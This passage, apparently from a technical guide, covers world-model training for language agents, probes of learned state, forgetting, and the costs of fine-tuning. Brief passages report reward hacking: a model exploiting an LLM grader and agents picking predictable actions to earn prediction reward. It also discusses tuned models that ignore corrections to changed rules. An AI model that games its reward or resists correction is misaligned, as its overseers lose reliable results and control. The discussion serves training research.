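Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, automatically limit the effect of unpredictable text by changing the training loss. If the model gives a token in the training text a probability of $p$, the usual loss, $-\log p$, pushes up the model's score for that token with a strength of $1-p$. Their loss, $1-p$, pushes with a strength of $p(1-p)$. Suppose the model gives a random confirmation code a probability of 0.01 and the correct order status a probability of 0.5. The usual loss pushes about twice as hard on the code as on the status, while the new loss pushes about 25 times harder on the status than on the code.

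The method also trains only on responses to actions the model was unsure about, skips tokens the model already predicts confidently, and gives prediction less weight as the agent succeeds more often. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised the success rate on household tasks from 70.0% with GRPO alone to 77.9%, and on the shopping site WebShop from 60.6% to 68.6%. Gains were smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model.

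This approach has a drawback for unusual rules. Before training, the model may give "in queue" a probability of only 0.02, so the new loss will treat the requeue as noise. If the developer knows which fields are random, masking them by name is safer.

*ENVRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second prediction task in which the model sees two consecutive states and names the action taken between them. The weights of both tasks start at 0.1 or 0.2 and fall smoothly to zero, so the end of training focuses on reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 72.8% to 77.4% on household tasks and from 56.8% to 67.0% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. Doubling the starting weight to 0.4 removed nearly all the benefit.

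Predicting the next state mattered more on household tasks, and naming the action mattered more on WebShop, where pages contain a lot of irrelevant text. Naming causes might also help an agent explain why an order is back in the queue, the kind of backward question that fine-tuned models often fail. But the method uses only neighbouring states, so the agent could wrongly attribute the requeue to the lookup, as it could with the single-step rules from dynamics grounding. The developer should include the full history or pair the states on either side of the batch.

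These gains may not come from learning the dynamics. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested a prediction loss on WebShop and found a gain of 11.0 points during training, but shuffled targets, which didn't match the actions, gave 9.9. In a formal test on 200 shopping goals, the gain from true targets shrank to 3.0 points, and a second run did 14 points worse than its baseline. The model may have benefited mostly from seeing more of the site's text. A developer can check for this by including a run with shuffled targets.

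Training a model to predict may help most when it doesn't learn the hidden state from reward alone. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studied this in small recurrent networks that had to track a hidden state. Training them to predict the true state barely helped on simple problems, which they had already learned from reward, but helped more on difficult ones.

### Rewarding good predictions

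Reinforcement learning can also train prediction directly. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, the model first attempts tasks to collect transitions. It then reasons about each recorded action and predicts the next state. A separate model turns the predicted and actual states into vectors, and the prediction gets a reward of 1 if the two vectors are close enough and 0 if not. GRPO trains the model on these rewards, with no information about whether any task succeeded.

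The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B for household tasks and Qwen3-8B for simulated customer service. These are the average success rates over three runs:

| Training | Household tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning to reproduce next states | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Reward for predictions | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Fine-tuning on next states, then reward for task success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
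| Reward for predictions, then for task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

In customer service, rewarding predictions helped about as much as rewarding success. On household tasks, it was a poor substitute for rewarding success but useful as a first stage of training. A control that rewarded only the correct format reached 15.1% and 32.2%, so most of the gain came from rewarding the predictions themselves. Rewarding predictions also outperformed fine-tuning on the same data, possibly because the reward doesn't depend on exact wording and the model can reason before it answers.

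When the reward for the household predictions was a language model's grade from 0 to 1, success fell to 3.6%, partly because the trained model learned to exploit the grader. A reward based on comparing vectors can miss important differences, since two warehouse screens that differ only in "picked" and "in queue" may have almost identical vectors. A developer could instead give the reward only when the important fields match exactly.

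It also seems safer to reward predictions in a separate stage than while the agent is working. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can earn more by choosing actions with predictable results. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* reports that such rewards caused agents trained with GRPO to collapse. A separate stage can use recorded transitions, so the model can't choose actions that are easier to predict.

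### Letting a small network explore first

In some environments, a language model needs so many attempts to find a good strategy that learning by trial and error is impractical. SCOUT, a method by Wang, Ma and colleagues, explores with a small neural network instead. The network has about 10,000 parameters, takes the state as numbers and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning on a CPU. The researchers convert 4,000 of its games per task into text, fine-tune the language model on the network's actions, and then train the language model with reinforcement learning.

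One task was to solve a 2×2 Rubik's cube scrambled by three turns. Qwen2.5-3B solved 4% of the cubes without training and 14% after reinforcement learning alone. After imitating the small network, it solved 89%, close to the network's own 91%, and further reinforcement learning added only one percentage point. The small network trained in about ten minutes, and the whole process used 9.6 GPU hours, compared with 24 for reinforcement learning alone.

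The small network doesn't have to be very good. With an early version that solved only 34% of the cubes, the language model still reached 60% by the end.

The method gives less evidence about whether the model learned how a cube moves, because imitation trained it only on actions. Three turns can produce at most a few thousand positions, so the 4,000 games may have covered most of them. However, in a separate test of generalization, a model trained on three-turn scrambles solved 58% of four-turn scrambles and 45% of five-turn ones, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of answers.

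SCOUT needs a fast simulator, a numerical state, a small set of actions and a reward. Many games and some laboratory simulations have all of these. A warehouse system with free-text requests doesn't, though a small network could still learn a numerical part of the job, such as timing releases around the batch. For a cube, a current frontier model could write a program that solves it, so a developer should try that before training anything.

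### Choosing the data

A model can learn how its environment responds from failed attempts, but training it on the actions in those attempts risks teaching it to repeat the mistakes. When an agent edits a picked order and misses the van, for example, the log accurately records the requeue rule. The developer can train on the system's replies in that log and mask the agent's actions. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, often fewer than 15% of Qwen3-8B's attempts succeeded, so most of the evidence about the terminal came from failures.

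A model learns very little from some failures. In the household environment, 43.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's actions were invalid. Training on its predictions with unfiltered data lowered task success to 2.9%, but training with only valid actions caused no such collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues also had to remove attempts with malformed commands before prediction alone helped on harder tasks. It makes sense to keep a few examples of each error message, particularly for mistakes the agent is likely to make, and drop the repeats.

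Ordinary logs contain too few of the rare actions that matter most. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* deals with this by training a helper model on a tenth of the data and having it predict each remaining transition ten times. Transitions that the helper nearly always gets right then have only a 10% chance of staying in the training set. Suppose a warehouse log has 10,000 transitions, of which 200 show a requeue and 7,000 others are easy. Thinning the easy ones leaves about 3,700 transitions and raises the share of requeues from 2% to about 5.4%.

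The data also need cases where the rule doesn't apply. If every edited order in the training set returns to the queue, the model may learn that all edits have this effect. The developer should add orders edited before picking, picked orders that nobody edited, and edited orders looked up before the batch had run. If the logs don't contain enough of these, the developer can create them in a test copy of the system. Random actions fill the gaps poorly, as the Sokoban results show, but several different agents will try more things than one agent would. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on data from a mixture of agents made the world model more useful to weak agents.

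Li and colleagues' results showed that the number of examples needed depends on the environment, but their models were learning to reproduce whole observations. When prediction only supports reinforcement learning, many fewer examples may be enough. In the EnvRL experiments, using 1/128 of the transitions for the prediction tasks gave a measurable gain, and more data generally helped more.

A developer can estimate how much data is needed by training on a quarter, half and all of the logs, then testing each version on the same held-out requeue cases. If errors are still falling with the full set, more logs will probably help. If errors have levelled off while predictions for ordinary steps are nearly perfect, the model more likely needs extra examples of the rare cases, or a field that the log doesn't record.

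## Checking that training taught the rules and not shortcuts

A fine-tuned model can predict held-out logs almost perfectly without having learned the rule behind them. If it has learned a shortcut that works under the training conditions, the shortcut also works on held-out logs from the same conditions, so the score stays high. Overfitting of the kind that spoiled the Forth runs is easier to detect because it lowers the held-out score.

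*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives an example from physics. A force pulls an object towards a fixed centre. Under one law the force falls with the square of the distance, and under the other it grows in proportion to the distance, but at a distance of 1 both give an acceleration of 1. An object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle under either law and is in the same position at every moment. No recording of that circle, however long or exact, can show which law applies. Starting the object at rest at a distance of 2 would distinguish them, because its initial acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second.

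The warehouse has the same problem if every batch in the logs ran on the hour. The logs then fit both "edited orders return at the next batch" and "edited orders return at the next full hour". The two rules predict different return times only after somebody moves the batch to half past.

### A model that predicts orbits but not gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of failure in planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters from scratch on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals. The model became very good at predicting the next position. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error on new systems was about a thousandth of the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

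Kepler could predict orbits too, by describing them as ellipses. Newton's law of gravity also answers other questions, such as how strongly the star pulls on a planet:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of planet and star and $r$ is the distance between them. To find out whether the model had learned anything like this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output forces. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor.

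They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the model's predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three didn't include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

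That comparison puts the transformer at a slight disadvantage. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the transformer had to infer the mass from two known forces that the researchers supplied for each test system. But mass can't explain the poor results for our own solar system, because there the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

### Do equal states get equal answers?

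Vafa and colleagues also propose a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalizes when it learns something new from a few examples. If the model has learned the environment's states, it should treat two histories that lead to the same state alike and distinguish histories that lead to different states.

Their simplest environment is a line of up to five positions. The agent starts at position 1 and moves right, moves left or stays. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. The researchers randomly label each position yes or no, fine-tune the model on 100 histories labeled by their final positions, and test it on other histories. A model that tracks position gives the first two histories the same answer, whatever the labels are. A model that uses only the last move may give them different answers,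 and it gives "right" and "right, right" the same answer even though they end at different positions.

One set of labels proves little, since two positions get the same random answer half the time. The researchers therefore repeat the process with 100 sets and estimate two probabilities:

$$P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

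Here $\hat m(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's answer for history $x$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state that the history leads to. Both scores are rescaled so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect.

They also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which the model sees only the list of moves and different orders of play can produce the same board. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Line: equal states alike | Line: different states apart | Othello: equal states alike | Othello: different states apart |
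|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer sequence model) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The pretrained models' top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time in both environments, so ordinary tests did not reveal these weaknesses. On the line, scores fell as the number of positions rose.

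The last row is a reason to be cautious about the probe. On Othello, a transformer with no pretraining scored higher than the pretrained one. Yet when both learned to predict which player had more discs on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the one without pretraining 75.4%, so pretraining had taught it something useful about the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also finds that a simple linear formula can read the board from an Othello model's activations with 99% accuracy, provided it labels discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The network therefore contains the information, but models don't consistently use it when they learn something new from a few examples.

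Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models partly sort boards by which moves are legal next. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. That makes sense for a model trained only to predict the next move. Similarly, a warehouse model trained only to predict the next screen could fail to distinguish edited orders from unedited ones, because they look the same on screen before the batch.

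### Language models on the same problem

The models in these experiments were small and trained only on coordinates or moves, so the results don't transfer directly to a language model trained on physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three such models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the other 440. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression again failed to find Newton's law.

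All three models could surely have stated the law if asked. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise which rule applied. That would still be a weakness in an agent, but another sentence in the prompt might have fixed it.

Models can also do better when they choose their own experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) puts language models in simulated worlds where the physics may differ from ours. After 16 rounds of experiments in one of these worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed a law, written as a short program, in which gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, so it was evidently not just reciting the textbook.

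### Do other training set-ups recover the law?

In 2026, three groups returned to the orbit problem. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the input format first. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as no more alike than two random words. After training, the model still had only a rough internal map of space.

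Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers. They added noise to past positions during training to teach the model to cope with its own errors, and varied how many past positions it could see. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover the shape of the ellipse and the force from the activations, using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit. With 100 past positions, $R^2$ was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force; with only two, it was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The model that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing by prediction error would have favored the model that better encoded Kepler's ellipse over the one that better encoded Newton's force.

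The restriction to two positions is important here because the third is hard to predict without calculating the acceleration. The star's pull was identical in every orbit, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned how force depends on mass.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to the test in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, arguing that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They froze an orbit model like the original and used a linear formula to estimate the force from its activations. On systems unlike those in training, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A formula search on the frozen model's estimates found a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover term, so the recovery was only approximate. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which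 every star had the same mass. These results are only partly reassuring for a developer, who has to use the fine-tuned model.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the coordinate tokens and changed the training. When the model also had to predict a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, the average squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.14 over five runs. A different variant gave the best results on force. It used positions relative to the star and an extra training task about how the model's internal state changes over time. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, the agreement between predicted and true force directions rose from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. This result comes from a single pretraining run, and the researchers didn't test whether the strength of the force scales correctly with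 mass.

All three replies recover part of the law, but none gets a fine-tuned model to produce one formula that depends correctly on distance and both masses. They do suggest two easy improvements for the warehouse. The log could include "40 minutes until the next batch" so that the model doesn't have to calculate it from "10:20". The training data could also include test runs with several batch schedules, so that the model has to take the schedule into account.

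### Four checks on a trained model

A developer can list the shortcuts that would fit the training logs, then build test cases where each shortcut gives a different answer from the real rule. Four kinds of test case cover most of these shortcuts.

The most direct check is to change one rule. In a test copy of the warehouse, the developer moves the batch to half past the hour and says so in the prompt. Predictions about requeued orders should then shift by half an hour, and all other predictions should stay the same. The prompt or the history has to contain evidence of the change, because without it a model that has learned the old rule perfectly is right to keep applying it.

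The developer can also test familiar actions in new combinations. If the logs contain edits after picking and cancellations after picking, the test can have an agent edit a picked order and then cancel it before the batch. This only works if the developer keeps every such combination out of the training set, since a random split will usually put some of them in both the training and test sets.

A simpler version of the inductive bias probe needs no extra fine-tuning. The developer writes pairs of histories that lead to the same state, such as one that edits an order and then checks the stock, and one that does the same two things in reverse. The model's predictions for the two histories should match. The developer also writes pairs that differ in one fact that matters, such as whether the edit came before or after picking. For these pairs, the predictions for the time after the batch should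 differ. Both kinds are necessary because a model that always predicts "picked" would pass every test of the first kind.

Finally, the untrained model should take all the same tests with the rules in its prompt. Without that comparison, a developer can't tell whether a new case is hard for any model or only for the one that went through training. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

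| Test (50 cases or pairs each) | Fine-tuned model | Original model with the rules in its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out requeue cases | 49 | 46 |
| New combinations of actions | 39 | 45 |
| Pairs with the same state | 45 | 47 |
| Pairs with different states | 41 | 46 |
| Batch moved to half past, as stated in the prompt | 11 | 44 |

The fine-tuned model scores highest only on cases like those it trained on. Its score of 11 out of 50 in the last row suggests that it either learned "the next full hour" or learned the real rule and now ignores the prompt. To find out which, the developer can leave the change out of the prompt and show a history in which two batches have already run at half past. If the model still predicts the full hour, it is probably not tracking batches.

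### Forgetting other abilities

Training on an environment can make a model worse at everything else. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* measured this for Qwen2.5-7B, after the researchers had taught it to predict next states in the household environment, either by supervised fine-tuning or by rewarding good predictions:

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for predictions |
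|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 77.3% | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 32.8% | 25.3% | 28.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.4% | 71.6% | 75.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 19.2% | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gap between the two trained versions is about seven answers. The losses were much smaller when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on customer service. General knowledge fell by 0.7 points with supervised fine-tuning and 0.3 with reward-based training. How much a model forgets therefore depends on the model and the data as well as the method.

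Other comparisons point the same way. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities. What best predicted forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had drifted from the original model's:

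$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. Suppose the original model chooses between two correct wordings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the drift is about 0.04. If it swaps them, the drift is about 1.76, although the answers are no more correct than before. Supervised examples often force such swaps because somebody else wrote them. Reinforcement learning works with answers that the model already gives, so it tends to settle on a correct answer close to its old habits.

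Drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem and 71% in the language models. In the toy problem, supervised training on examples chosen to minimise drift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of data matters more than the choice of method. A developer can measure drift on warehouse prompts alone, without testing every ability the model might lose. However, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that drift alone doesn't fully predict forgetting, so measuring it can't completely replace those tests. The paper also finds that supervised fine-tuning learns faster and disrupts more of the original network.

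There are exceptions in both directions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B caused broad forgetting in a Gemma model but much less in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose style was closer to the teacher's. That Qwen3 model also beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can make a model lose the ability to solve some problems in its training set while it learns to solve others. In mathematics, these losses cancelled much of the gain in average success, and the model could solve a smaller share of problems within 32 attempts.

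### Ways to limit forgetting

The simplest way to reduce forgetting is to lower the learning rate. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked in supervised fine-tuning but also kept the model from scoring as high on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Training on the model's own correct answers, collected once before training, still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain on the new task. Collecting fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially, and takes less compute than generating them at every step.

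A model can't write correct answers about a rule it has never been shown. The developer would have to put the requeue rule in the prompt while the model writes its examples, as suggested earlier. The answers would still be in the model's own words.

Mixing examples of older tasks into the training data also helps. So does penalising drift from the original model, as in the self-distillation method that Kaplan and colleagues used for new facts. For agents that keep learning new tasks, *TSRL* (2026) uses expert examples only in states that are hard for the agent, and reinforcement learning in all others.

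Another option is to have the original model give the final answer. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the fine-tuned model answers first, and its answer goes into the original model's prompt. In two examples from a task about food, the original model gave about 30% of its attention to a useful answer and 16% to an irrelevant, made-up one. For the warehouse, the fine-tuned model could predict what an edit will do while the original model replies to the customer. With a LoRA adapter, both can run from the same base weights.

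### Outdated rules and ignored corrections

A trained rule can also become wrong when the environment changes. Christou and colleagues measured this in a model that forecasts a pendulum's motion from two images, using equations of motion stored in its weights. With the pendulum it had trained on, the model's average error in acceleration was 0.41. When they lengthened the rod without giving the model the new length, the error rose to 2.74. The model was still far more accurate than one without such equations, whose error was about 10 in both cases, so an outdated rule may be better than none.

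A language model has an advantage over the pendulum model because someone can tell it what has changed. There seem to be no direct measurements of whether a fine-tuned agent uses this information when its environment changes after training. The closest evidence comes from tests of general instruction-following, such as keeping to a required format. On one of these, IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 71.3% to 68.4% after supervised training on household states, and to 69.3% after training with rewards for predictions. These losses are small, but following a format doesn't require a model to give up something it has just learned.

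The model is likely to have trouble with corrections. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, thousands of logs with an hourly batch leave very little probability for any other schedule, and one sentence in the prompt may not outweigh them. If the schedule never varied in training, the model also wasn't trained to look for it in the prompt.

The developer can measure how easily the model accepts a new schedule by asking the same 50 questions under three conditions: with no mention of the new schedule, with one sentence about it, and with that sentence plus a log of a batch at the new time. If the trained model needs the log before it switches to the new schedule and the original model doesn't, training has made it harder to correct. A model that sticks to the old schedule in all three conditions isn't safe to use after a change.

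To prevent this, some training examples should state a different schedule in the prompt and show the outcome that follows from it. The model then has to learn that an edited order returns at the next batch, and to get the time of that batch from the prompt. Other details likely to change, such as opening hours or approval limits, can be varied in the same way or left out of the training data. If the model still gets a changed rule wrong, the developer can switch off the adapter and put the new rule in the original model's prompt until a corrected adapter is ready.

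## What training costs to do and to maintain

Even a tuned model that passes all these tests may cost more than it saves. A prompted agent pays to read its notes on every call, while a tuned one has most of its costs up front. Let $F$ be the cost of training and upkeep over the model's working life, $T$ the number of prompt tokens that training removes, and $p$ the price per token. On price alone, training pays when the number of calls $N$ satisfies

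$$N > \frac{F}{T\,p}.$$

Suppose the warehouse agent's prompt contains 20,000 tokens of rules and notes. At $1 per million tokens, reading them costs 2 cents a call, so $5,000 of training breaks even at 250,000 calls. An agent calls the model at every step, so if each customer request takes ten steps, training breaks even after 25,000 requests.

Prompt caching removes most of this saving. The provider stores its processing of text that many prompts share and charges less to reuse it. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the break-even point rises to 2.5 million calls.

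### Current prices

Discounts for cached text are now often larger than that. The table uses OpenAI's prices from late 2026 and those on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. It assumes the tuned model costs the same per token as the prompted one.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | Calls to recover $5,000, no caching | Calls to recover $5,000, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
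| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | 250,000 | 5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 125,000 | 2.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 31,250 | 625,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 31,250 | 1.25 million |

OpenAI also charges for caching text, at 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours. With GPT-6.1 Terra, storing the warehouse notes for a 12-hour shift costs 5 cents. Reading them 1,000 times during the shift costs about $1, compared with $20 without caching. The discount generally applies only to text that is identical from the start of every prompt, such as a fixed rulebook, and not to logs retrieved for a particular order.

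The computation is often a small part of the $5,000. OpenAI charges $5 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 mini and $25 for GPT-4.1. If each of the 3,700 transitions in the earlier thinned warehouse log took 1,000 tokens, three passes over the log would cost about $56 on the smaller model and $278 on the larger one. Reinforcement learning is more expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI listed it at $100 an hour for o4-mini, so $5,000 would buy 50 hours.

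The rest is mostly people's time, spent collecting logs, setting up a test copy of the system and checking the result. A careful developer would do some of this work for a prompt too, so the $F$ in the formula should include only the extra cost of training.

### Faster answers and smaller models

OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* gives two further reasons to train. Shorter prompts can reduce response times, and a small tuned model may do a job that would otherwise need a larger one.

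Removing notes from the prompt may save only a little time, because a model processes prompt tokens largely in parallel and caching avoids much of that processing. The model writes its answer one token at a time, so long reasoning usually takes more time than reading long notes. At 100 tokens a second, 4,000 tokens of reasoning take 40 seconds. At GPT-6.1 Terra's output price of $5 per million tokens, they also cost 2 cents, twenty times as much as reading the cached notes. Training the agent to answer correctly with less reasoning could therefore save more than training that only shortens the prompt.

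Switching to a smaller model can save more still. Suppose each call has 2,000 tokens of new input and 500 tokens of output, in addition to the 20,000 tokens of notes. At OpenAI's prices, ignoring the charge for storing the notes, a call costs:

| Option | Notes | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra with cached notes | 0.8¢ | 1.6¢ | 2.0¢ | 4.4¢ |
| Tuned GPT-4.1 mini without notes | none | 0.16¢ | 0.16¢ | 0.32¢ |
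| GPT-6 Luna with cached notes | 0.02¢ | 0.02¢ | 0.025¢ | 0.065¢ |

Replacing the prompted Astra with the tuned GPT-4.1 mini would save about 4.1 cents a call, so it would take about 123,000 calls to recover $5,000. Most of the saving comes from using a smaller model rather than from leaving the notes out of the prompt. But GPT-6 Luna costs a fifth as much as the tuned model, even with the notes in every prompt. If Luna passes the warehouse tests with those notes, training GPT-4.1 mini would never pay for itself. A developer should test a cheap current model this way before training an older one.

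Older comparisons made small tuned models look better. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* reports an experiment from the GPT-4 era, in which models corrected errors in Icelandic sentences. The measure was BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference answer:

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 62 |
| GPT-4, three examples in the prompt | 70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 78 |
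| GPT-4, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 87 |

The smaller tuned model scored higher than the larger prompted one, but it was trained on 1,000 examples, compared with only three in the prompt. Adding retrieved examples to the tuned GPT-4 lowered its score by four points.

The same guide compares "learned" memory to attending classes for six months before an exam, and "in-context" memory to having the textbook in the exam. It recommends training for problems that need learned memory, and prompting or retrieval for problems that need in-context memory. This roughly matches the earlier distinction between habits and rules. The guide adds that many of OpenAI's largest customers used only prompts and retrieval.

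### Moving a working prompt into the weights

A developer who already has a good prompt can use it to produce the training data. In context distillation, which Snell and colleagues described in 2022, a model learns to answer without the prompt as it previously answered with it. The original model, with the notes, acts as the teacher. A copy without the notes is the student, and training minimises

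$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid n, x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $n$ is the notes, $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\pi_0$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. For a picked order that someone has edited, the teacher might give "in queue" a probability of 0.95 and the untrained student 0.05. Training moves the student towards 0.95. The self-distillation described earlier works similarly, but its teacher sees feedback on one attempt instead of a standing set of notes.

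Training on a teacher model's answers requires a set of requests but no existing correct answers, since the teacher writes the answers. The trained model also learns the teacher's mistakes, unless the developer checks the answers against the log and removes the wrong ones.

A simpler version uses only the text of the answers, so it works even when the provider doesn't reveal probabilities. The student can be a smaller model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends improving the larger model's prompt until it performs well, saving its outputs, and training the smaller model on those that meet the developer's criteria. It suggests starting with 50 good examples and reconsidering the task or prompt if training on them makes no difference.

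Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested context distillation with Qwen2.5-0.5B on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or adding seven to a number. Before distillation, the model scored almost zero without examples and averaged 89.3% with 16 examples in the prompt. After distillation, it averaged 88.0% without examples.

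However, the distilled skill depended heavily on the format of the question. Training had used the labels "Input" and "Output". On five other formats, accuracy after distillation fell to 20.5%, while putting examples in the new format in the prompt gave 79.9%. The other kinds of fine-tuning did little better than distillation. A new screen layout could therefore stop an agent from using what it learned, even if the warehouse's rules stay the same. Training on several layouts should help with those layouts, but the developer also needs to test one that the model hasn't seen.

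Skianis and Likas mainly studied a different way to move a prompt into weights, in which a frontier model inspects a smaller model and rewrites some of its weights directly, without gradient training. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon received 16 worked solutions to school mathematics problems and edited Qwen2.5-1.5B. These are the averages over four runs, each tested on 200 new problems:

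| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original model, problem only | 40.8% |
| Original model, with "Let's think step by step" | 59.0% |
| Original model, with 16 worked solutions | 67.4% |
| Edited model, problem only | 59.1% |

The edit achieved about 69% of the improvement that the worked solutions gave. But the five-word instruction did just as well, and adding it to the edited model brought no further gain. The edit probably taught the model to reason before answering and little else from the solutions, so it would save only a few tokens over the best short prompt. Before distilling a long prompt, a developer should check which parts of it improve the model's performance.

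### Access to fine-tuning

Developers have fewer places to fine-tune models than they did a year ago. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers on May 7, 2026. On July 2, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027.

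Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026. A company that tuned GPT-4.1 nano in April 2026, a year after its release, would have had about six months of use. By November, OpenAI listed training prices only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and marked both as deprecated.

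A developer who downloads an open model keeps its weights regardless of what a provider decides, but has to find hardware to train and run it. Skianis and Likas estimate that training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, by ordinary fine-tuning or context distillation, takes about 120 GB of memory. At that size they trained only small updates such as LoRA adapters, which need less memory.

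Keeping the model running also costs money when nobody is using it. If a rented GPU costs $2 an hour (an invented price), leaving it on all month costs about $1,460. That would pay for GPT-6.1 Terra to read the cached warehouse notes 1.46 million times. Sharing one server among many adapters spreads the cost, so a company with fifty warehouses has a better case for fine-tuning than a company with one.

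Other companies that train models for customers set their own terms. Before paying, a developer should find out how long the company will host the trained model and whether it lets customers download the adapter and run it elsewhere.

### Retraining

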